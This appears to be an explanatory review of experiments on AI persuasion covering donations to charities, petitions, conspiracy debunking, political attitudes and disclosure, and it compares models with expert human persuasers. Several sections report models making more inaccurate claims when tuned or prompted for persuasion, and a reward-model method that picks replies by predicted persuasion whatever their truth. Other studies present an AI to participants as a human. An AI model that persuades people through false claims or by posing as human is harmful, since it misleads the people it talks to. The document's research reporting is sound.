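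*Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a cleaner test of whether an appeal's author affects how much people give. Participants read an advertisement for the World Wildlife Fund and then divided £1.50 between the charity and themselves. The advertisements were written by people, by Meta's open model Llama 3.1, or by people working with the model. Another group read the charity's mission statement instead.

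Average donations barely differed. The researchers found moderate evidence that people writing alone were less effective, but most participants seemed to give about what they would have given anyway. Only one charity was available, so the appeals could not redirect money from one charity to another. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that a short appeal influences which charity people give to more than how much they give.

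### A conversation with real money at stake

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans in four studies. In the last, they gave British participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant had a text conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with a model that discussed a neutral subject. The persuasive conversations typically had five turns and took ten minutes. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

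The researchers chose Save the Children because the canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes for the best results. They told Claude to focus on concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.

The study included 2,888 participants. In the November 2026 version of the paper, Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the £1 bonus compared with the neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. These increases equal £213 and £66 per thousand conversations.

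| Comparison | Extra donated per conversation | Extra donated per 1,000 conversations | 95% confidence interval per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and the neutral chat | 21.3p | £213 | £166 to £260 |
| Canvassers and the neutral chat | 6.6p | £66 | £15 to £116 |
| Claude and the canvassers | 14.7p | £147 | £113 to £181 |

According to the study's summary, Claude was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is less certain than the gap of 14.7p because the estimate for the canvassers is imprecise. If the canvassers' true effect were near the top of its estimated range, Claude would be closer to twice as effective.

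The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers. Even if every extra donor had given the full £1, they would account for only about 6p of the 14.7p gap, so most of it must come from larger gifts. Among donors, those who had talked to Claude gave 12.9p more on average.

Participants also rated their conversation partner, and Claude scored higher than the canvassers on every persuasive technique in the questionnaire. The largest difference was in helping people form a concrete plan to act. The researchers caution that people who feel convinced may rate their partner highly on everything.

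The canvassers were working in an unfamiliar medium. They could not paste in prepared text and could not start typing until the participant had replied. A canvasser on a doorstep has a voice and a face, and is harder to turn down than one typing in a chat window. The result applies to typed conversations with strangers, where text-based fundraising happens, and provides little evidence about door-to-door canvassing.

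In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, typically about four and a half months after the conversation. Everyone who came back received a new £1 bonus and the same choice as before. Neither the conversations with Claude nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. The estimated gap between them was 1.4p, with a confidence interval from −2.2p to 5.0p, which excludes an advantage close to the original 14.7p. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

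This fading matters less to a charity than to someone trying to correct a false belief. Save the Children keeps the first donation whatever the donor does later, and an emergency appeal needs to influence only one decision. But the finding is evidence against the idea that a single conversation turns people into more generous donors. A conversation might still produce lasting income if it led someone to set up a monthly payment, though the study tested only one-off gifts from a bonus.

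### Why a change of attitude is a poor guide

Most research on persuasion by AI measures attitudes, which may not predict donations. In their petition study of 14,779 British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear link between a conversation's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. Charities may therefore be unable to test their appeals with cheap attitude surveys.

The first of the study's two experiments also measured donations. Participants received a random bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4 and could give part of it to the organisation behind the petition. A persuasive conversation raised donations by 8p on average, or 4.9 percentage points of the bonus. This is much less than Claude's 21.3 points in the Save the Children study, but the models here were instructed to seek signatures rather than donations.

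The researchers then let participants raise more money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, worth about 7p. This effect was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded, so the evidence on effort is weaker than the evidence on signatures.

Factual information helps to explain why changes in attitudes did not match changes in actions. The types of conversation from which people reported learning more also tended to change attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match). Reported learning had no such relationship with signing (−0.15).

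The instructions given to the models also affected people's support for the petition differently from whether they signed it. In the first experiment, telling a model to present facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But signing rose by about 12 points with the factual approach and 13 points with the others.

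The second experiment compared eight strategies directly. The table shows the four for which the researchers highlight the effect on signing.

| Strategy | What the model did | Extra signatures per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Chose freely among the other seven strategies | 23.7 |
| Concrete planning | Helped the person decide when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Growing commitment | Led the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
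| Facts about the issue | Presented evidence that the cause was important and urgent | 16.2 |

Facts about the issue were the most effective strategy for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures. All eight strategies still raised signing, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. Getting someone into the conversation mattered more than the choice of strategy.

The conversations changed attitudes mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, but increased action mostly among those who did. People who already agree have little room to change their attitudes, but may never have got round to signing. If donations follow the same pattern, a charity will gain more from talking to its existing sympathisers than from trying to win over sceptics.

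The malaria experiment seems to conflict with this, because the model used evidence there and people moved money. The two findings are compatible if choosing between charities resembles forming an opinion. Evidence can help a donor who has already given up a dollar decide which charity should get it, but a donor who could keep the dollar may accept every fact about malaria and still keep it. The petition study offers some evidence against this explanation. Its researchers measured both outcomes after the same conversations and found no evidence that facts about the issue affected what people did, including their choice between charities, more than other approaches did. However, those facts were about the petition's cause, not how much good each charity does, so the result does not settle the question.

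The petition results do not mean that fundraisers should avoid facts. In the Save the Children study, Claude was told to use facts about what a donation would achieve. These differ from facts about how serious a problem is because they give the donor a reason to act now. Claude used only this approach, so the study cannot show how much of Claude's success came from the approach and how much from the model.

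### Do people give less when they know?

The participants in the Save the Children study did not know that a model had written the text asking them for money. A charity that told its donors this might get a different result.

In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues found evidence of a large penalty for disclosing AI involvement. Participants received fundraising letters written by people or by AI, some of which the other had edited. Human and AI letters raised donations by similar amounts when readers did not know the letters' origin. When the researchers disclosed that AI had played a part, the increase disappeared, even if AI had only edited a person's letter.

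People's beliefs about who wrote an appeal may affect their giving more than who actually wrote it. In the World Wildlife Fund experiment, Biswas and colleagues found that participants could not reliably tell human advertisements from AI ones. But Spanish-speaking women who believed that AI had written their advertisement gave substantially less, and were much more likely to give nothing. The differences in the other groups were in the same direction, but they were small and could have been due to chance.

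This is weaker evidence than a controlled disclosure because the researchers did not assign participants' beliefs. People who had already decided not to give might have been more likely to suspect that AI was involved. Niu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing which participants to tell about the AI.

Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes three studies with a more encouraging result. Thomas Talhelm and co-authors showed people an appeal and told them it came from either a human or an AI fundraiser. In the first study, 345 participants read about a seriously ill girl and decided how many of 100 tokens to give her. The researchers later converted the tokens into real money.

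| Tokens donated out of 100 | First person ("I need help") | Third person ("She needs help") |
|---|---|---|
| AI fundraiser | 69.8 | 44.8 |
| Human fundraiser | 50.2 | 74.7 |

Using the first person raised donations to the AI fundraiser by 25 tokens, although Talhelm had expected it to sound strange from an AI. The human fundraiser did better in the third person, by about the same amount. The second and third studies, with 355 and 663 people, used other causes. The pattern disappeared when the appeal described an anonymous group instead of one identifiable person.

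Averaged over both styles, the AI fundraiser received about 57 tokens and the human about 62. The AI label therefore did not greatly reduce donations on average, although the result depended heavily on the wording. Differences of 25 tokens from a change of pronoun are surprisingly large, and each of the four groups had only about a hundred people or fewer, so other teams should repeat the result before charities change their letters because of it.

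Talhelm's studies and the letter experiment made different comparisons, so their results do not directly contradict each other. In Talhelm's studies, everyone knew whether the fundraiser was supposed to be an AI or a human, and the main comparison was between the two. Niu and colleagues compared people who knew about the AI with people who did not. However, Chicago Booth reports that AI messages meant to pass as human performed worse in Talhelm's research, which is harder to reconcile with a large penalty for disclosure. The safest reading is that disclosure can remove the benefit of an AI appeal but does not always do so.

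Surveys suggest more resistance. In YouGov's *Bots for good?*, 59% of British adults opposed donation appeals personalised by AI. Chappell and Koshy's *Donor Perceptions of AI* (2026) asked 1,020 American donors how they would react if a charity announced that it was using AI. About 32% said they would be less likely to give, and 11% more likely. The share who said they would be less likely to give had hardly changed since 2024, although many more donors described themselves as very familiar with AI.

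These statements are about a hypothetical charity, and people often act differently when they receive a real appeal. They may also give generously to an appeal because they do not know that a model wrote it, so high donations in a blinded experiment do not show that donors accept appeals written by models. In the same American survey, 70% were concerned about charities presenting AI bots as humans, and a charity that did so would risk losing donors when they found out.

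### Small sums from the researchers' pockets

All the donated money came from bonuses that the researchers gave participants, which are easier to give away than wages or savings. In the two experiments with cancer charities, people donated about 81% and 71% of their bonus on average, and few people would donate close to that share of their income.

High starting levels of giving affect the results in two ways. A person who was already going to give the whole bonus cannot give more, which hides some of the effect of a good appeal. A person who cares little about an unexpected pound may also give it away after mild encouragement but refuse a similar request for £50. The second problem is more serious for applying the findings, because charities rarely ask for such small sums. AppcoUK's donors to Save the Children gave an average of £36.50 each.

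The petition study varied the size of its bonuses, which allows a limited check on whether the effect depends on the amount at stake. The conversation raised donations by 12p for the £2 and £4 bonuses, compared with 8p across all four sizes. The effect in pence was therefore greater for larger bonuses, but 12p is only about 4% of an average bonus of £3. It would be rash to assume that this pattern extends to a gift of £100.

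In *The impact of timing and type of donation decision on charitable giving*, Chugunova, Nicklisch and Schnapp (2025) studied donations from income that participants earned through an online task. More people donated, and they gave larger amounts, when they were asked for a share of their future income instead of a fixed sum. Whether they decided before or after working made no detectable difference. The way someone asks can influence gifts from earned money as well as from a windfall. The experiment did not involve AI, so it does not show how much a conversation with a model would add.

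The donation figures don't show how much a charity would earn from a chatbot. Participants in the Save the Children study were paid about £12 an hour. At that rate, a thousand ten-minute conversations would cost £2,000 in participants' pay and raise an extra £213. A real charity would not pay people to listen, but it would have to find people willing to talk to its chatbot for ten minutes unpaid. Many would leave, and those who stayed would probably be keener on the charity than the average participant.

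A donation during an experiment may also replace a later one. Someone who gives Save the Children 21p more during the experiment could put 21p less in a collecting tin a few days later, so the conversation would have redirected money without increasing total giving. Testing this would require tracking everything people give over months, from their own money and to their usual charities. So far, the experiments support only the claim that a ten-minute conversation with a capable model can get people to donate a noticeably larger share of a small bonus on one occasion.

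## What makes these messages persuasive, and does it cost accuracy?

A language model may change someone's mind because it supplies good evidence, fits its case to the individual, or is pleasant to talk to. People may also trust a machine to be neutral when they would suspect another person of having an agenda. If people respond mainly to factual claims, anyone who wants to persuade them has a reason to make the model produce as many claims as possible, and some may be inaccurate.

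### Evidence

The team behind the 2024 conspiracy experiments changed the debunking conversation one feature at a time to see which changes weakened its effect. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. The table shows how the altered versions differed from the standard one.

| Change to the conversation | Explanation it tests | Did belief still fall? |
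|---|---|---|
| The researchers said openly that the AI aimed to change people's minds | People don't notice the attempt to persuade them | Yes |
| Participants were there to debate the AI | People give way because the chat feels cooperative | Yes |
| The model offered information without trying to persuade | The model uses clever persuasive technique | Yes |
| The model's replies were half as long | The volume of text wears people down | Yes |
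| The researchers measured belief in another way | The rating question produces the result | Yes |
| One tailored message replaced the dialogue | The back-and-forth does the work | Yes |
| The model argued without facts or counterevidence | Evidence does the work | Little or not at all |

The 2025 summary of the experiment reports no effect in the condition without counterevidence. But the November 2026 version of the paper says that removing facts and arguments "substantially reduced" the effect, so a small effect may have remained.

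The researchers also analysed what the model wrote and found that reasoning was the only type of tactic that statistically accounted for changes in belief. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the model's evidence. These findings are weaker than the experimental comparison, because the researchers did not randomly assign the tactics within a conversation and people are not always right about why they changed their minds.

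A model that has to argue against a conspiracy theory without facts or counterarguments has very little material to work with. The experiment therefore shows that the conversation needs substance to be persuasive, but it does not separate the effect of new facts from that of good reasoning about familiar ones, or show that the facts have to be true.

Political opinions also respond to information. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 British political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. The study included 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts at random. A basic prompt only to be as persuasive as possible moved attitudes by 8.34 points. A prompt to present plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, 27%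 more and the most of any prompt.

These results count against the view that people mostly reject facts that conflict with their identity. But some beliefs may be harder to change with facts. The psychologist Kerem Oktar told Nautilus that "functional" beliefs tie people to their families, religions and political groups, so giving one up can damage those relationships. He would not expect information alone to change such a belief much. This fits the weaker effect in the conspiracy research among people who considered their theory central to their understanding of the world.

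### Tailoring to the person

A model can tailor its argument to a person by using a profile of them or by responding to the reasons they give. The use of profiles has attracted more public concern, especially after claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used personal data to target voters in 2016.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising messages. In the simplest, the prompt included the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In the other two, the researchers trained models on conversations that came with up to nine further details, such as age, education, party and trust in AI. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5%. No method added more than one point.

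However, the model without personal information still read and answered everything the participant wrote. The comparison therefore shows how much a profile adds to a conversation, but provides little evidence about the value of answering someone's actual reasons.

A single tailored message still reduced conspiracy beliefs, which suggests that much of the benefit of a dialogue comes from addressing the right points. In the political experiments, by contrast, a dialogue clearly outdid a static message. A generic message may miss objections that a tailored message can answer in advance. This would explain both results, but the explanation is tentative because the experiments covered different subjects. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) offers a similar explanation for the debunking results: people had their own arguments acknowledged and then saw facts that directly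 undermined them.

If this is right, a persuader has little need to collect information about each person beforehand, because people reveal the most useful information when they explain what they think.

### Rapport

Some of the prompts in the political experiments relied on rapport more than information. In deep canvassing, a method human campaigners use on doorsteps, the persuader asks about a person's views and listens before making any argument. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Both prompts were significantly less persuasive than one that simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

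The methods may still work when people use them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that listeners may see an AI as less empathic than a person, which would make a method that depends on empathy less effective when an AI uses it.

In the debunking research, larger falls in belief were also associated with factual argument, and not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. Leaving out the pleasantries did not weaken the effect. In a Wall Street Journal interview carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Rand said that outright condescension made a difference only when people knew they were talking to an AI. When the researchers introduced the model as an expert, a condescending version worked just as well.

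Rand added that condescension made people less interested in talking to the experts. The experiments probably understate how much rapport matters elsewhere, because participants are paid to stay in the conversation, while other users may leave a rude chatbot before they read its evidence.

### Trust in a machine

If a model persuades people because they see it as a neutral machine, it should persuade them less when they think it is a person. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. Some participants were told they would be talking to an AI, and others an "expert". GPT-4o wrote the replies in both cases, in either a neutral or a more human-like tone.

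Belief fell by about 10 points among people who discussed a conspiracy theory, and by about 5 points among those who discussed another claim that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific theory of disease. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports falls of about 12 and 6 percentage points, but those figures are relative changes in per cent. The experiment had no control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, so the arguments may not account for all of the fall.

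The label was only partly convincing. Of the people told they had an expert, 45% later described their partner in ways that showed they believed it was human, while 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out under the expert label (47.5%) than under the AI label (42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers counted everyone who dropped out as unchanged.

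Ballot and colleagues later found that presenting the AI as a person did make it more persuasive. They recruited 554 people in Britain and the United States who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to argue against it. To make the human label believable, they invented a backstory for the partner, delayed the replies and added occasional spelling mistakes. Compared with an unrelated chat, the conversation lowered belief by 7.9 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a person. Participants also rated the supposed person as more neutral than the AI.

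Part of this gap may come from how the researchers chose their final sample. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human but made no equivalent exclusion in the AI group, so the people who remained under the human label may have been more trusting to begin with. To explain the conflict with the earlier study, Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people may be warier of AI on health questions and that public opinion of chatbots may have worsened since then.

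The two studies conflict on whether a human label helps, but neither supports the idea that the conversations work because people know they are talking to a machine. Distrust of the machine does reduce the effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that the model was biased against their party.

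On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest warning, so the warning reduced the effect by 28%. The warned participants wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped listening. The warning had a larger effect on complete reversals of opinion. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34.4% reversed their view without a warning and 22.1% did so after the strongest warning.

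Nearly three quarters of the average persuasive effect remained after an explicit attack on the model's neutrality. Trust affects how much people are persuaded, but it cannot be the main reason the messages persuade them.

### Training a model to be more persuasive

If these messages persuade mainly through evidence, developers could make a model more persuasive by making it larger, so that it has more information to draw on, or by training it to use the information it already has. Hackenburg and colleagues tried both approaches.

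The researchers measured a model's size by the computing power used in its initial training. Each tenfold increase was associated with a 1.59-point gain in persuasion. A cleaner comparison, limited to open models that the researchers had given identical further training, showed a gain of 1.83 points. Among commercial models, which their developers had trained in different ways, size had no reliable effect.

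Post-training, the further training of a finished model, often mattered more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers estimated that a model would need more than 100 times the computing power of the largest current models to gain as much from size alone. OpenAI does not publish enough about its post-training to show what made the difference.

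The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. In one method, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily have been chance.

The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 persuasive conversations and recorded how each participant's attitude had changed.
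2. They trained a version of GPT-4o on these records to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive a reply would be.
3. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 possible replies.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The persuading model does not have to change, because the gain comes from choosing among its drafts. The score depends only on predicted persuasion, so a false reply scores as high as a true one if both are predicted to be equally persuasive.

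The reward model added 2.32 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3 points. It raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, a gain of roughly 50%, in line with the paper's headline figure of up to 51%. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An organisation with little money could therefore build a persuasive model without having to work around a commercial model's safeguards.

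Commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points on an effect of 9.8. Their drafts may have been too similar for the choice between them to matter.

### Counting the claims

To find out what the more persuasive conversations had in common, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims that the persuading model made in each of more than 91,000 conversations. They call this count "information density". For a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers, with a correlation of 0.87.

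Prompts that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted for facts, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation, and 75% among commercial models. These figures describe differences between versions of the conversation, not differences between individual participants.

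The number of claims also cannot be the whole explanation. The reward model increased the open models' output by only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, this would add about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32 points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better-chosen claims or clearer presentation.

The link is also less certain than an experimental result, because the researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make the model sound more confident or organise its case better, and either could persuade people. Slowing a model to human speed would test the link more directly, because the model would have time for fewer claims.

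### What the gains cost in accuracy

The researchers then used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. These ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the two professional fact-checkers. However, the claims in that comparison all came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it is less certain that the checker was equally reliable for claims from the other models.

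Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The table shows how this share changed with each way of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 GPT-4o | 3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Prompt asking for facts | 2.3 points across all models | −16 points for March 2025 GPT-4o; −14 and −10 for GPT-4.5 in two studies |
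| Ten times the computing power, identical post-training | 1.8 points | Larger models were more accurate |
| Personalisation | 0.4 points | No figure in the main article |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 points, possibly chance | +4.9 points |

Accuracy dropped most clearly with the prompt that asked for facts. Under that prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. A newer and larger model was not necessarily more accurate. In the second study, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

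Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effects of combining the most persuasive options. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, then looked at their actual results.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
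| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives a rough estimate of how many accurate and inaccurate claims a participant read. The average conversation contained about five accurate claims and one inaccurate one, while the most persuasive contained about 16 accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones.

Even so, more persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among the open models with identical post-training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on persuasive conversations improved accuracy without making the models detectably less persuasive. Particular methods of making models more persuasive caused the losses in accuracy. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, so the size of these losses may be different today.

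### Persuading voters

A companion study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues, also published in December 2025, tested whether models could influence election choices. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) is the best short account of it. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers told the model to be respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to the participant's political preferences. According to Nature Asia, the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

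The conversations raised support for the chosen candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, which measures how strongly people favored the candidate, not how many switched sides. Vargiu and Nai describe this effect as larger than the average for political advertising. About a third of it remained a month later. The model had more effect on people who opposed its candidate than on those who already supported that candidate.

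The effects were larger, above 10 points, on the less familiar question of whether to legalise psychedelic drugs, which Massachusetts voters were deciding. The team also ran experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

Facts seemed to matter here too. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about a candidate's personality. Supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success of the 27 rhetorical strategies the researchers compared. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive.

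Most of the models' claims were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. This held across countries and models. Vargiu and Nai attribute the difference to imbalances in the models' knowledge. Their training text might contain more accurate material supporting one side. A fact-checking method that favoured the left would produce a similar pattern, so the finding also depends on whether the checking was neutral.

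Either way, the same instruction to be truthful did not make both sides equally accurate. A campaign could tell its chatbot to be truthful and still spread more false claims than its opponent.

### Do false claims persuade?

The most persuasive conversations contained more errors, but this does not show that the errors persuaded anyone. False claims might be especially convincing, because an invented statistic can fit an argument perfectly. Alternatively, a model that has to produce many claims might run out of true ones and start producing false ones.

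The figures for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o give some support to the second explanation. The model made roughly 10 claims under the other prompts, about eight of them accurate, and roughly 25 when asked for facts, of which 15 or 16 were accurate. So it could make more accurate claims than it did under the other prompts, but only about half of the 15 extra claims were accurate, compared with 78% of the claims under the other prompts.

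A shrinking supply of good material could explain this result. It could also occur if a request for facts made the model more specific, because "waiting times rose by 14% in 2023" is harder to get right than "waiting times have risen". The researchers did not compare equally specific claims, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers tested more directly whether false claims persuade by telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims without making the model more persuasive. The estimated persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary request for facts, a difference that could have been due to chance.

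This test is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one more inaccurate claim in every 40. Even if inaccurate claims were much more persuasive than accurate ones, the effect of such a small increase on persuasion would be hard to detect.

The researchers also looked at the average change in attitudes for each version of the conversation, using an equation of this form:

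change in attitude = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

Each extra accurate claim adds b to the change, and each extra inaccurate claim adds b + c because it counts in both terms. If inaccuracy itself made a claim more persuasive, c would be positive, but c was not significantly positive in any of the three studies.

Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as some evidence that the inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion, not a cause of it. That is reasonable, but the false claims could still have had an effect. If c is zero, an inaccurate claim persuades as well as an accurate one, so a model would gain from each false claim it added. The estimate is also uncertain because versions with more claims tended to have more inaccurate ones too, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

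Other experiments show that a model can persuade without making many errors when the evidence supports its position. In the 2024 debunking conversations, a fact-checker found almost no errors. Decades of published evidence contradict most well-known conspiracy theories, so the model had plenty of accurate material to use. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at arguing for a false theory. How much persuasiveness a model loses by staying accurate therefore probably depends on how much true evidence exists for its position.

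A decisive experiment would randomly vary only whether the claims were true, keeping their number, specificity and style the same. The political experiments instead varied the models, prompts and training, each of which changed several features of the conversation at once.

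## Do models persuade better than skilled people, and does the effect last?

A model can write factual claims much faster than a person can type them. If claims are what persuade people, a model should beat even a skilled human in a typed conversation.

In early comparisons, models had little or no advantage over skilled people. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans messages about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and deportations, written by either GPT-4 or professional political consultants. GPT-4's ordinary messages were about 2 to 3 points more persuasive on average, but only the messages supporting positions associated with the political right had this advantage.

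Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The conversations raised support for such policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the video raised it by 0.35. In a second experiment, a newer Claude model did no better than real campaign advertisements. Neither experiment compared the model with a person in conversation, who could answer objections as a video cannot.

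### A live contest

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues built a website where people and models competed to persuade the same listeners. The research ran from October 2025 to May 2026. The first three studies measured attitudes in 16,088 conversations with 4,055 participants, and the fourth was the Save the Children donation contest.

Human persuaders logged in during fixed four-hour windows. When a participant arrived, the software assigned them at random to a human persuader, a persuasive model or a control chat with ChatGPT-4o on a neutral subject. Participants rated a statement about British policy before and after the conversation. The two sides took turns writing, and the participant could leave after two turns. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person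 or a machine.

The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. All had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier political experiments.

The debaters chose the contest's ten policy statements by discussing the options and voting for the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. All the other persuaders then argued the same ten, so any advantage from the choice would have gone to the debaters.

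The weakest human group was ordinary people with no preparation, recruited from Prolific, an online research panel. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations. They invited roughly the best tenth to the main contest. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

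| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect on attitudes | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the best tenth | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
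| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | About 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 hours of practice in total | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The tournament winners and debaters were paid more per conversation the more persuasive they were relative to the AI, so they had a direct reason to try to beat it. The models were more persuasive than every group, and each difference was statistically significant.

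A group's average could hide a few exceptional individuals, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two studies. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the models. This method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, which could conceal an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the models' average, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if every person had been exactly as persuasive as the models.

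The models led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who initially disagreed with the statement, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the models

The researchers next tried to close the gap from both sides. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters used a coaching tool based on the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions and see how much each of their past conversations had persuaded the listener. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

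After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their effect on attitudes rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance. Compared only with the models in the same study, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching (instead of the 4.6 in the table) and by 4.1 points afterwards.

For the other half of the test, the researchers made some models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and told them to write about as much as a debater. The debaters' messages had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted models' messages had averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second.

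The models did not follow the length instruction reliably, so the researchers changed the requested length each day, using this formula:

requested length = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of the planned conversations already finished, and M is the model's average length so far. Suppose E is 51 words and M is 60 words halfway through the planned conversations. The next request is for (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words. If the model wrote messages of that length from then on, its final average would be 51 words. The slowed models actually averaged 55 words.

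At this length and speed, the models were about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Models without these restrictions in the same study were 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted ones.

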